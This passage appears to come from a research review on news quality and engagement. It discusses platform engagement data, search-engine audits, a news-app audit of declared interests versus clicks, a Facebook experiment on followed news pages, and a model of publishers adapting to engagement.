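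$$\log_{10}(1+E_{ip})=\alpha_i+\beta Q_{ip}+\varepsilon_{ip}.$$

The baseline $\alpha_i$ captures everything constant about the poster, such as a large following or a talent for catchy text, and $\varepsilon_{ip}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. The logarithm keeps a few viral posts from dominating. The researchers measured both quality and log engagement in standard deviations and combined the seven platforms, which gave a $\beta$ of −0.011. When quality rises by one standard deviation, log engagement falls by about 0.01 standard deviations, so an outlet's quality barely helps predict how well any single post will do.

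Only people who share links of varying quality contribute much to this estimate. Someone who links only to conspiracy sites has no high-quality posts to compare with the low-quality ones. The estimate could therefore leave out much of the low-quality news in circulation, because a few accounts often post most of it. In the Bluesky data, ten accounts posted 62% of all links to low-credibility sites.

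Comparing posts by the same person also doesn't hold the story constant. Suppose someone shares *New York Times* articles every morning out of habit, but links to an obscure site only when a story there astonishes them. The comparison is then between their routine posts and their most striking ones, and their followers may be responding to the stories rather than the outlets.

This kind of explanation is more plausible because the pattern came more from weak engagement with popular high-quality outlets, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually strong engagement with low-quality sites. Followers may scroll past a link to a famous newspaper because they have already seen the story. The pattern remained when Mosleh and colleagues controlled for paywalls, which could also have reduced engagement.

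The 7% advantage is small compared with other influences on engagement. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment, the top article in a list got more than twice as many clicks as the bottom one. The advantage is also too small to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding of no significant difference. A feed that ranks purely by engagement would still favour a low-quality post over an otherwise equal high-quality one, but posts seldom differ only in quality.

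### Politics and the quality ratings

Right-leaning outlets tend to receive lower quality ratings, so the 7% could reflect politics. Mosleh and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they controlled for each outlet's political lean, the relationship between quality and engagement became slightly stronger ($\beta$ of −0.013).

The differences between platforms are also evidence against a purely political explanation. News drew more engagement when its political leaning matched that of most news on the platform. If low-quality links did well only because they were conservative, they should have done badly on Bluesky and Mastodon, where most news was liberal, but they had an advantage there too.

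Mosleh and colleagues point out that politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate news sites much as professional fact-checkers do. This is a better answer to the charge that raters are biased than pooling several expert ratings.

### Views and replies on X

Only X supplied view counts. A person's lower-quality links also got more views there, but this relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one with engagement. As a rough illustration, suppose a low-quality post gets 7% more engagement and 1.4% more views. Engagement per view is then about 5.5% higher, so most of the advantage comes from how viewers react rather than from a larger audience. The effects of reaction and audience size can't be separated completely, because engagement leads X to show a post to more people, who can then engage with it.

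It is less clear why the extra engagement brought so few extra views. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm may limit the spread of low-quality posts because some groups of users ignore them. They also suggest that the followers who reshare such posts may have few followers themselves.

*Friends as Sensors* (2026) offers some evidence against the idea about followers. It compares the news shared by well-connected users and by randomly chosen ones. The median NewsGuard score was 91.25 for the well-connected users and 90 for the random ones, so quality hardly varied with a user's connections. But this comparison covers users in general, and the followers who reshare one person's low-quality links could still be unusual.

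Replies may be part of the explanation. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* compares posts on X from the 2024 US election that drew the same total engagement. On average, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. For every 100 engagements, that leaves an average of 67 likes, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts and about 54 on high-credibility ones. A count that excludes replies, as Mosleh and colleagues' does, will therefore tend to be higher for low-credibility posts even when total engagement is equal.

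In the weights X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If reliable outlets draw relatively more replies, X's formula would have scored their posts higher than a count of likes and reshares suggests. That could explain part of the weak relationship with views, although nobody has tested it on the same posts.

### What likes and reshares leave out

People can like a post without opening the link, and many who read an article never like anything. People can reshare a post to endorse it, warn others about it or mock the outlet. Mosleh and colleagues' counts therefore measure how an audience reacts to a post, but not how much of the article anyone reads or whether they want more like it.

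The counts also don't show whether the same people respond to both kinds of news. Suppose 100 of a poster's followers like every link to a reliable newspaper, while 107 different followers like every link to an unreliable site. The unreliable site gets 7% more likes, yet nobody has engaged with a source they would reject on reflection. The same totals could come from a single group of people who all say they want reliable news but sometimes like links to unreliable sites, and only that group would show a gap between engagement and stated preferences.

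In NYU Stern's *Echo Platforms*, Allen argues that the patterns reflect "human tendencies, not just technical ones", because they appear on very different systems. The best support comes from Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Low-quality links had a particularly strong advantage there, so the advantage doesn't depend on engagement-based ranking.

That rules out one cause but leaves several besides the audience's taste. On Mastodon, a post still reaches more people when followers reshare it, and those people can then like it. Posters choose which stories to share, and publishers' strategies can also make low-quality news look more popular. A ranking algorithm could still add to the effect on X, even if the effect can occur without one.

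### What search engines showed and what people chose

Researchers can separate a platform's influence from its users' choices more directly if they record both what the platform displayed and what people did next. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) did this for Google Search in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, asking survey participants to install a browser extension that recorded their search results and other browsing around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge*, reports totals of 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020.

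The researchers measured exposure as the set of links on the first page of results. They counted a follow when someone visited one of those links within a minute. Overall engagement covered all the pages people visited in the browser, however they got there.

Robertson and colleagues found that unreliable news and news matching participants' own politics were both more common in the links people followed, and in their browsing overall, than in what Google had shown them. According to Nature Asia, the difference for unreliable news was largest among strongly right-wing users. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the small political differences in what people were shown came mostly from their search terms.

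Robertson and colleagues conclude that people engage with unreliable news on Google Search mainly because of their own choices rather than Google's curation. Clicks on search results support this well, because users chose from a known list of links. Overall engagement is weaker evidence, since it includes pages that people reached from other platforms. A visit that began with a post in a Facebook feed would count as the user's choice, even though Facebook's algorithm influenced which posts the user saw.

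The participants were also unusual. They had agreed to let researchers monitor their browsing, and the researchers deliberately included many strong partisans in the 2018 sample. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while many people read news on their phones.

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, followed this up with about 14 billion pages of Bing search results. They sampled searches that could lead to news sites rated by NewsGuard, again using 60 as the cutoff for reliability. Links to unreliable sites appeared on only 1.4% of result pages in the 2022 sample and 0.9% in the 2023 one. Links to reliable sites appeared on 27% in 2022 and 41% in 2023.

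Greene and colleagues then picked out searches for an unreliable site by name, such as "breitbart". These accounted for less than 2% of searches in both samples, but about 82% of visits to unreliable sites from search. In the 2022 sample, people visited an unreliable site after 93% of these searches and 0.3% of all others.

Typing an outlet's name takes more intention than liking a post that happens to appear, so these searches suggest that much of the traffic from Bing to unreliable sites comes from people who were looking for those sites. They resemble reader C in the earlier table, who clicked on unreliable outlets and gave them most of the coins. But searching by name can also be a habit, and a person who wants one site at one moment might give it only two coins out of ten. People also search for reliable outlets such as NPR by name, so the 82% doesn't show that unreliable sites have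 especially devoted readers.

Greene and colleagues couldn't follow individuals over time, so they don't know how people first heard of the sites. Someone who first sees an outlet in an engagement-ranked feed and later searches for it would appear in the Bing data to prefer it independently of the feed.

These results provide little evidence about what happens in a feed. People who want the BBC can type its name into a search engine, but a feed has no query, so the platform has to guess what its users want, usually from their earlier engagement.

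### An app with declared interests and clicks

News apps often ask new users to select topics and publishers that interest them, as Google's Preferred Sources does with outlets. If the company also records clicks, a researcher can compare each user's stated interests with their clicks. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) made this comparison in an audit of a mobile news app between January and June 2026.

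The app held two kinds of stated preference. One was a list of topics and publishers that each user had selected. The other was a set of weights showing how much interest the user had in each. The app created the weights when people signed up, and users could change them later. The weights amount to a set of shares, like the coins in a budget allocation.

Park had both a profile and clicks for 698 users. For 77.22% of them, the topic they clicked most often was one they had declared an interest in. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The most popular topic in the app drew 69% of all clicks, so anyone who listed it had a good chance of a match.

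Park therefore calculated two baselines. When Park shuffled the lists of interests among users, so that each person had a stranger's list, the match rate was still 61.54%. When Park instead gave each user a random list of the same length, weighted toward popular topics, the rate was 54.81%. The match rate for people's own lists was about 16 percentage points higher than for strangers' lists. Their own lists included the top topic for about four in ten of the users whom a stranger's list would have missed.

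A stricter measure, the Jaccard index, compares the whole list of declared topics with the three topics a person clicked most. It divides the number of topics that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. If someone declares politics, science, health and sport but mostly clicks on politics, crime and celebrities, the lists share one topic out of six, and the index is 0.17. The average in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists and 0.14 for random ones.

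Both measures indicate that people's declared interests help predict what they click. The match between interests and clicks is not close on either measure, though part of the mismatch comes from how the measures work.

### How a few clicks can look like a large gap

More than half of the 698 users had fewer than five clicks in six months. Suppose a reader wants equal amounts of politics and science and tosses a coin to choose the topic of each click. The first two clicks have a 50% chance of being on the same topic. If they are, the records would show that the reader asked for an even mix but read only one topic, even though their clicks followed their wishes exactly.

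The Jaccard index has the same problem. A user who declares eight interests and clicks on one article can score at most one eighth, even when the article is on a declared topic. Limiting the sample to users with at least five clicks raised the average index from 0.23 to 0.30, and requiring at least ten raised it to 0.31. This rise is consistent with sparse clicks inflating the gap, though some of it may reflect real differences between frequent and occasional readers. Shuffling the lists is a useful check because it leaves everyone's clicks unchanged, so users with very few clicks affect the baseline too.

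The problem is worse for publishers, because there are many more of them than topics. Park compared users' weights with their clicks using cosine similarity. For weights $w_j$ and click shares $c_j$ across options $j$, this is

$$\cos(w,c)=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}.$$

The measure equals 1 when a person's weights and click shares are the same, and 0 when the person clicks only on options they gave no weight. The average was 0.452 for topics and 0.080 for publishers. Judging by the publisher average, people seem to almost completely ignore the sources they say they like.

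However, a reader who clicks only on sources they like can get an equally low score. Imagine someone who gives equal weight to $n$ options and then clicks once on each of $k$ of them. The formula simplifies to $\sqrt{k/n}$, which gives the following scores:

| Options with equal weight | 2 clicks | 5 clicks | 10 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 topics | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 300 publishers | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

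Every click in this table goes to something the reader asked for. With two clicks, the scores are close to the averages in the app. How closely they match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, and real users don't spread their weights evenly. But the table shows that a score of 0.080 could arise even if people's clicks matched their wishes. It could also arise if most people clicked on publishers they had never listed, and we can't tell from the average which happened. Park reports chance baselines for topics but not for publishers, so we can't compare 0.080 with chance.

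Park encountered the same effect when comparing the variety of topics in the app's recommendations with the variety in people's clicks. The recommendations looked much more varied, by 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the app had recommended far more articles than people had clicked. When Park randomly sampled each user's recommendations to match their number of clicks, the difference fell to 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. A smaller effect remained after this correction, with the largest topic taking up about 8 percentage points more of people's clicks than of the matched recommendations.

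### Headlines, tabs and old profiles

Clicks also matched declared interests more closely in topic tabs, which drew only 14% of clicks, than in headline sections, which drew about 65%. The topic that a user clicked most in the tabs had an average weight of 0.195 in their profile, compared with 0.122 for the topic they clicked most in the headlines. People who open a topic tab have already decided what they want to read about, whereas headline sections present stories they may not have been looking for. Different kinds of people may also favour different parts of the app, so the comparison doesn't prove that headlines pull readers away from their stated interests.

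The app kept only the latest version of each profile. If some users changed their declared interests to match what they had been reading, the agreement between declared interests and reading would be partly circular. Personalised recommendations could also raise the agreement by showing people more of what they had asked for. This effect was probably limited, because the recommendation lists that Park could check contained only 11.29% of the articles people clicked on the same day, while a random list drawn from that day's recommended articles would have contained 9.13%.

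More importantly, Park's data include each article's topic and publisher but no rating of the publisher's reliability. A user who declares an interest in a respected newspaper but clicks on a conspiracy site would therefore show the same gap between stated sources and clicks as a user who does the reverse. Ranking by stated preference would improve source quality in the first user's feed and lower it in the second's.

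### The missing combination

Each of these studies has part of the information needed to test for a gap in source quality:

| Study | What the platform displayed | What people did | What people said they wanted | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosleh and colleagues | Views, on X only | Likes and reshares | Not recorded | Rated |
| Robertson and colleagues | Google results | Pages followed and visited | Not recorded | Rated |
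| Greene and colleagues | Bing results | Links followed | Only searches for a site by name | Rated |
| Park | Recommendation lists | Article clicks | Declared topics and publishers | Not rated |

The records with quality ratings show that low-quality links get slightly more likes and reshares per post across very different platforms, and that people choose more unreliable news than Google shows them. But they don't show which readers want something better, like B in the earlier table, and which don't, like C. A company with data like Park's could begin to tell them apart by adding reliability scores for the publishers, if it looked only at users with enough clicks and compared the result with chance.

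## A field experiment on which news pages Facebook users follow

Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, combined reliability ratings with the stated preferences of more than 3,000 Facebook users in the United States. In a five-week experiment in early 2025, they recorded which news pages the users followed, asked the users what mix of news they wanted, and gave some of them an easy way to change which pages they followed. Those users moved modestly closer to the mix they had described. Others learned how reliable their pages were but got no easy way to change them, and the set of pages they followed stayed the same.

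Following a page is a request to keep seeing what it publishes, so a follow is harder than a click to attribute to momentary curiosity about one headline. Follows also matter a good deal for what people read. Earlier work by Levy found that followed pages supplied 41% of the news in people's Facebook feeds, and Facebook's ranking system also uses follows as a signal.

### Measuring what people follow, believe and want

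Participants logged in through Facebook and let the researchers see which pages they followed, about six news pages on average. Each page's reliability was its outlet's NewsGuard score, which adds up points for nine criteria, from 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content to 5 for naming authors. Its slant ran from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and reflected the politics of the Facebook users who shared the outlet's articles. The *New York Times* scored −0.55 and Fox News 0.8. The news pages a participant followed made up their portfolio, whose reliability and slant were the averages across those pages.

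The researchers explained both scales, tested whether participants understood them, and removed the 11% who failed a test twice. They asked the remaining participants to estimate the average reliability and slant of their own portfolios, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a prize. Participants also marked their bliss point on a grid with slant on one axis and reliability on the other.

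For a portfolio with average slant $S$ and reliability $R$, and a bliss point at $S^*$ and $R^*$, the distance between them is

$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{S-S^*}{\sigma_S}\right)^2+\left(\frac{R-R^*}{\sigma_R}\right)^2}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviations $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_R$ puts the two scales in comparable units. The researchers also measured the distance on each scale separately.

Participants knew the slant of their portfolios fairly well. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the true values for slant, but only 0.19 for reliability. Of those whose pages had an average reliability score below 60, 31% thought the average was above 80, while 59% of those whose pages did average above 80 placed them lower.

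Most participants, liberal and conservative, asked for high reliability. Braghieri and colleagues report an average gap of 15.1 points between actual and desired reliability, about the difference between the *Huffington Post* and the *New York Times*. This is probably an average distance in either direction rather than an average shortfall, so it includes people whose pages were more reliable than the mix they requested. Participants in the main analysis followed pages averaging about 86 out of 100, so their average shortfall would have been only about 14 points even if all of them had asked for 100.

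Some of those people may have misjudged the scale, since participants underestimated the reliability of most major outlets. Someone who believes that the *New York Times* scores 75 and asks for an average of 85 wants news more reliable than the *Times*. But the *Times* scores 100, so that person's bliss point, taken literally, would call for news less reliable than the *Times*. Dividing coins among named outlets avoids this problem because participants don't have to translate a preference into points on an unfamiliar scale.

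### What each group saw

About a week after the first survey, 2,182 people returned for a second one, and the researchers assigned them at random to six groups. A control group received nothing. Three groups saw an interface with one list of 12 news outlets they didn't follow and another of up to 12 that they did. A button beside each outlet let them follow or unfollow it, and the change took effect in their Facebook account immediately. Nobody paid or encouraged them to change anything.

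One of these three groups got only the interface. Another also saw the slant of every outlet listed and of their own portfolio, and the third saw reliability instead of slant. A fifth group got the same reliability information, including scores for the outlets they would have been offered, but not the interface. The researchers used the sixth group to test whether participants were trying to please them.

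The table gives the average change relative to the control group immediately after the second survey. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Group | Reliability (0 to 100) | Absolute average slant (0 to 1) | Distance to bliss point (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface alone | +0.5 | −0.058* | −0.12* |
| Interface and slant information | +0.1 | −0.052* | −0.12* |
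| Interface and reliability information | +2.5* | −0.073* | −0.12* |
| Reliability information alone | −0.1 | −0.001 | 0.00 |

The gain of 2.5 points in reliability is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Braghieri and colleagues compare it to adding the *New York Times* to a portfolio of the *Huffington Post*, *Jezebel* and *Slate*. Four weeks later the gain was still 2.3 points, and the effects on slant had also mostly lasted.

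Absolute average slant measures how far a portfolio leans to either side. If someone who follows only the *New York Times* adds Fox News, the average slant moves from −0.55 to 0.125. The portfolio then looks far more moderate, although Fox News is more partisan than the *Times*. Much of the change in the experiment was of this kind. The share of pages from the opposite political side rose from about 2% to 8%, while the average partisanship of individual pages barely changed. A participant whose bliss point was in the centre might have wanted centrist outlets or a balance of opposing ones, and both can produce the same average.

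### Why information alone changed so little

People in the information-only group gave more accurate answers when the researchers asked them again about the reliability of major outlets. But by the end of the experiment they had added an average of 0.09 pages, compared with 1.90 in the group that saw the interface but no new information. In the interface-only group, 71% of participants followed or unfollowed at least one page.

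These results are hard to reconcile with the usual economic account of news choice, in which people pick the best outlets given what they currently believe. On that account, a reminder without new facts should have little effect on which outlets people choose, but useful facts should have some. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) wrote in the pre-analysis plan for *Demand for Online News, Inertia, and Misperceptions* that they would treat substantial changes in the interface-only group as evidence of inertia, and that they expected information alone to have little effect.

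The null result for information is fairly precise, ruling out an average gain in reliability of more than about a third of a point. However, when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population, reliability information alone reduced absolute average slant by 0.021 after four weeks, a small but statistically significant effect.

Their explanation keeps ordinary tastes but changes when people act on them and which outlets they consider. Reader $i$ values following outlet $j$ at

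$$u_{ij}=\alpha\hat r_{ij}-\gamma\,|s_i-s_j|,$$

where $\hat r_{ij}$ is how reliable the reader believes the outlet to be, and $|s_i-s_j|$ is the distance between the reader's politics and the outlet's. The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much each matters. Following more pages also has a cost, because news crowds out other posts. In the usual account, the reader compares all outlets and keeps the best portfolio. In the alternative, the reader leaves the portfolio alone until something prompts a decision, and then considers only the outlets that are easy to see or recall at that moment.

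Suppose a reader values following outlet X at 2, Y at 5 and Z at −1, with the drawbacks of following already subtracted. The reader follows X, has never thought of following Y, and followed Z years ago because a friend shared one of its articles. A reader who weighed every outlet would follow X and Y instead of X and Z. Learning that Y is more reliable than expected won't change what the reader follows unless an occasion to follow Y arises. A list of Y and Z with a follow or unfollow button beside each could let the reader fix both mistakes in seconds.

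This is the salience model, in which an outlet has to be prominent in someone's mind or on their screen before they will choose it. The August 2025 draft of Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman's *Frictions in News Consumption* describes two stages, in which friends, algorithms or the researchers make some outlets salient and users then choose among those. The 2025 discussion paper of the same title uses the name "salience model", but the 2026 paper replaces it with "passive portfolio formation", a looser term that also covers inertia and small inconveniences. The newer term fits the evidence better because the interface did several things at once. It prompted people to think about their pages, showed them particular outlets and reduced the work to one click. The information-only group saw scores for the outlets they would have been offered but followed almost none, so seeing the outlets wasn't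 enough by itself. But the prompt and the buttons always came together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Braghieri and colleagues argue that effort alone can't explain the result. They estimate that following a page on Facebook takes about three seconds, worth 2.5 cents at the rate they paid participants. But that estimate leaves out the effort of remembering to follow a page or thinking of a suitable outlet, which are the obstacles the salience model describes.

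Participants' answers and behaviour support the model. Only 28% said they usually follow a news page because they went looking for it, while 55% said they do so after someone shares one of its posts and 17% after Facebook suggests it. Seventy per cent didn't remember the last news page they had followed, and of those who thought they did, only 8% named it correctly. Over the four weeks after seeing the interface without extra information, just 6.3% of people added any outlet that wasn't on its list.

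If friends and algorithms usually decide which outlets come to mind, a skewed set of suggestions will produce skewed portfolios even among people with moderate tastes. There is some evidence of such a skew in politics. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Article-level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, found that extreme articles were much more likely than moderate ones to be widely shared on Facebook. The support in the August 2025 draft for a similar skew toward unreliable outlets is weaker, because that skew is inferred from the gap it is supposed to explain.

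In the model, a gap can arise without a taste for bad news, either because people never revisit old follows or because better outlets never occur to them. The experiment offers more support for the second explanation, since most of the change came from additions. Participants could remove pages as easily as they could add them, but only 20% removed any, either because they were mostly content with their old pages or because they saw little reason to remove pages that rarely appeared in their feeds.

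Mistaken beliefs about reliability are a third cause, and they mattered only once people had a chance to act. The group that saw reliability scores in the interface ended up about two points higher than the group that saw the same interface without them. Neither group had to resist temptation, so this part of the gap doesn't depend on impulse, the cause emphasised in many formal models.

### How much of the change came from the menu

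The researchers left outlets with reliability scores below 60 off the list of pages to follow because they didn't want to promote misinformation. The list offered two popular outlets for each combination of three political positions and two reliability bands, 60 to 75 and 92.5 or above. Fox News, ABC News and *Mother Jones* were in the lower band, and the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and NPR were in the higher one.

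In their plan, Braghieri and colleagues wrote that any rise in reliability would therefore be partly mechanical. They planned to check whether reliability also rose when they counted only medium- and high-quality outlets. The 2026 paper instead reports a simulation that, for each person in the interface-only group, followed and unfollowed as many pages as the person had, but picked them at random. Averaged over a thousand repetitions, random choice lowered reliability, and the real participants did clearly better.

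Choosing outlets at random from the menu could lower reliability because most participants already followed reliable outlets. The 12 default outlets average about 85, slightly below the average portfolio. But an average across the sample would combine gains for some people with losses for others. Republicans in the sample followed about five news pages averaging 77. If one of them added two random outlets from the menu, their average would rise by about 2.3 points, nearly as much as the effect of the interface with reliability scores. For a Democrat with seven pages averaging 89, the same change would lower the average by about 0.9 points.

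Both groups chose from the same menu of outlets, so the menu can't explain why the group that saw reliability scores chose differently from the group that didn't. Those two points are the most convincing evidence that participants wanted reliable sources and would choose them when they could recognise them.

Still, participants could not add outlets scoring below 60, and the simulation draws from the same restricted list. Participants chose well among acceptable and good outlets, but some might have followed a conspiracy site if one had been offered. A platform that built such an interface would have to decide whether to exclude low-scoring outlets, and the experiment provides no estimate of what would happen if it included them.

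The menu's political balance also explains much of the change in slant. Because the slants on the menu average close to zero, a left-leaning participant with six pages averaging −0.45 who added two random outlets would move to about −0.34. That shift of about 0.11 is larger than the 0.06 seen in the interface groups, so participants seem to have chosen outlets on their own side more often than they would have by chance, while still adding some from the other side.

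The August 2025 draft compares random and actual choices by how much of the distance to people's bliss points they closed:

| | Random choices from the menu | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Slant (group with slant information) | 9% | 11% |
| Reliability (group with reliability information) | 6% | 11% |

By this measure, random clicking would have achieved most of the improvement in slant and about half of the improvement in reliability. The 2026 paper instead compares participants' results with the best they could have achieved with the same menu and number of changes. Participants achieved 56% of that best result on slant with the interface alone, and 56% on reliability with reliability information.

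The two sets of figures are compatible because people who add two pages to a portfolio of six can't move its average very far, even if they choose perfectly. But the smaller percentages are the relevant ones for explaining the gap. Nearly nine tenths of the distance remained after participants had seen a balanced menu and the relevant information, and had a button for making each change. A longer menu or repeated prompts would probably close some of that distance. The rest could reflect a liking for entertaining or familiar pages, careless answers on the grid, or bliss points that describe the news people think they ought to want.

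### Pleasing the researchers and trying things out

People who have just seen reliability scores in a survey can guess what the researchers hope they will do. The researchers used the sixth group, of 310 people, to test whether this affected their choices. They told this group that they would no longer see which pages participants followed, then showed them the interface with reliability information. The researchers gave up their access to the accounts and told participants how to verify this. Four weeks later, they unexpectedly asked for access again, and 99% of those who took the final survey agreed.

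Reliability in this group rose by 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 in the observed group at the same time. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to be the main cause. It could still be a substantial cause because, judging by the reported p-value of 0.24, the data would also fit a true difference of up to 1.4 points, more than half of the observed group's gain.

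This test covered only the version of the interface with reliability scores. Without any new information, 71% of people changed their pages, but the experiment did not test whether people would do the same unobserved. A person in a paid survey who sees 12 "follow" buttons may press a couple simply because they are there. The privacy also could not have affected the bliss points, which participants had given a week earlier to researchers who had just explained what reliable journalism is.

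Two findings count against another possible explanation, that participants were trying out outlets from curiosity. Of those who followed something new, 86% already knew at least one of the outlets they chose. Participants also later dropped only 5% of the pages they had added, even though the final survey showed them the same interface again, with the unfollow buttons. That second look makes it less likely that they kept pages they disliked simply because they seldom revisited their follows.

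### From following to reading

About 500 participants had installed a browser extension that recorded their visits to news sites, which makes it possible to check whether the outlets people follow affect what they read. Over the following month, people in the control group visited the sites of 9% of the outlets on their potential menu. Assignment to the interface raised that figure by about 2 percentage points. It also raised the share of those outlets that people followed by 19.5 points, so each new follow appears to have raised the chance of a visit to that outlet's site by roughly 10 points (Braghieri and colleagues give 10.55 before rounding).

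That calculation assumes that the interface affected visits only by getting people to follow pages. But if seeing an outlet's name brings it to mind, as in the salience model, some people may have visited its site without following it, and the estimate for each follow would then be too high. Visits that came through Facebook are better evidence of an effect through the feed. A new follow raised the chance of at least one such visit by 4 percentage points, from about 1%.

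The extension worked only on computers, so it missed news that people read on their phones. The experiment provided little evidence that participants' overall news diets improved. Across the three interface groups, the share of people who visited at least one highly reliable news site rose by 5.8 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Participants reported slightly more trust in the news on Facebook and slightly more satisfaction with it, although the increase in satisfaction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

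These effects also depend on how much news Facebook shows. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to 40 news organisations' posts fell by 78% over that period as Facebook ranked news lower. Facebook ended that policy in 2025, the year of the experiment, so a follow would presumably have led to fewer visits a year earlier.

The sample was not typical of Facebook's users either. About 73% were women, 62% had a college degree, and 55% were Democrats, compared with 15% who were Republicans. The main effects were similar after weighting by these and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for an unusual willingness to let researchers inspect one's account. All participants already followed at least one news page, so the results don't cover people who get all their news from friends and recommendations.

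The experiment suggests that follows are a less reliable statement of what users want than is commonly assumed. A user may have followed a page years ago, after a friend shared a single article, and may not remember doing so. A ranking system that gives extra weight to followed pages therefore repeats some of the influence of past feeds, much as one trained on clicks does. Platforms would get a more current signal by asking users to briefly review their sources, as some products' source settings already allow, though the outlets listed would influence the answers.

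## How publishers' strategies can make readers seem to prefer false news

Participants in Braghieri and colleagues' study followed different pages once the researchers changed which outlets they saw. Publishers also influence what readers can choose from, because they decide what to print and can adjust it in response to likes and clicks. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024) modeled this process mathematically in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*. In the model, readers who want true stories but can't tell them from false ones may still engage more with the false ones, because the publisher runs more false stories when engagement is high.

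### A publisher that reacts to engagement

The model is a repeated game between a publisher and one or more readers. In each round, the publisher releases a true or false story, and each reader either engages with it or ignores it. Readers who prefer the truth gain from engaging with a true story and lose from engaging with a false one. A misinformation publisher benefits only from engagement with false stories, perhaps for ideological reasons or because such stories are easier to produce.

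The probability that the publisher's next story is true depends on whether the last one was true and on the share $e$ of readers who engaged with it. If the last story was true, the probability is $\alpha+\gamma e$. If it was false, the probability is $\beta+\theta e$. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities of a true story when nobody engages, and $\gamma$ and $\theta$ determine how much those probabilities change as engagement rises. A publisher that becomes less truthful as engagement rises has negative $\gamma$ and $\theta$.

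Let $F$ be the long-run share of stories that are false. Let $E_t$ be the share of all stories that are true and get engagement, and $E_f$ the share that are false and get engagement. In the long run, the share of true stories must equal the average probability that the next story is true:

$$1-F=\alpha(1-F)+\beta F+\gamma E_t+\theta E_f .$$

Solving for $F$ gives

$$F=\frac{1-\alpha-\gamma E_t-\theta E_f}{1-\alpha+\beta}.$$

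This equation doesn't describe what readers want or how they decide. Readers control how much they engage, but the publisher controls how the false share changes with engagement. Stewart and colleagues adapted the idea from research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' scores.

For example, a publisher with $\alpha=\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=\theta=-0.8$ makes 10% of its stories false when nobody engages and 90% when everyone does, so the equation becomes $F=0.1+0.8E$, where $E$ is total engagement. If a reader engages with 20% of stories, 26% of the stories they get are false. If they engage with 80%, 74% are false. The table follows one reader through a quiet period and a busy period of 100 stories each.

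| | Quiet period | Busy period | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of engaging with any story | 20% | 80% | |
| True stories | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Engagements with true stories | 14.8 | 20.8 | 35.6 |
| False stories | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Engagements with false stories | 5.2 | 59.2 | 64.4 |

Over both periods, false stories get 64% engagement and true ones 36%, although the reader never told them apart. Within each period, true and false stories do equally well. The difference appears only when the periods are combined, much as pooling a well-known poster with an obscure one gave a misleading average earlier. It would also appear if the two columns represented two readers with separate feeds, one who rarely engages and one who often does.

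The responsive publisher gains from this arrangement, getting 32 engagements with false stories for every 100 stories it runs. With the same swings in engagement, a publisher that always made half its stories false would get 25.

### Readers who learn slowly

The gap in the example depends on engagement going up and down. If the reader's engagement stayed at 50%, half of the stories would be false, and true and false stories would get the same engagement. So the model also needs a reason why a reader who wants the truth doesn't find a good level of engagement and stay there.

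In many of the simulations, Stewart and colleagues gave readers 2 points for engaging with a true story and took away 1 point for engaging with a false one. Against the publisher in the example, a reader's average score per story is $E(1.7-2.4E)$. The score is highest at an engagement of about 35%, where 38% of stories are false. It is negative when engagement is above 71%. A reader who worked this out would settle at 35% and show no gap.

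The simulated readers search by trial and error instead. They try a slightly different level of engagement, compare the new score with the old one and switch with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma(w_{\text{old}}-w_{\text{new}})}},$$

where $w$ is the score and $\sigma$ is how much attention the reader pays to it. Take a reader at 80% engagement who tries 75%, which is better for them. With $\sigma$ at 1, the value in the main simulations, they switch 53% of the time. If they try 85%, which is worse, they still switch 47% of the time. Over many steps, the small difference pulls their engagement down, but along the way it wanders a great deal. With $\sigma$ at 100, they would almost always accept the improvement and almost never the change for the worse.

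"Inattentive" therefore describes readers who barely notice whether reading an outlet does them any good. Braghieri and colleagues' participants were poor at judging how reliable their own pages were, so slow learning about outlets is plausible. But the effect weakens quickly as readers learn faster. When Stewart and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 1 to 10, engagement with true and false stories became nearly equal.

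The effect also weakens when readers can sometimes judge a story directly. If the reader in the example could tell one time in five whether a story was true, and their engagement otherwise swung between 20% and 80% as before, true stories would get 52% engagement and false ones 48%, so the reader would no longer seem to prefer false news.

But even perfectly rational readers would not avoid false news completely. With the same scores of 2 and −1, an outlet is worth reading as long as more than a third of its stories are true, so a publisher could make nearly two thirds of them false and keep these readers. This helps explain why misinformation sites also run true stories, since an outlet that printed only falsehoods would lose every reader who cared about accuracy.

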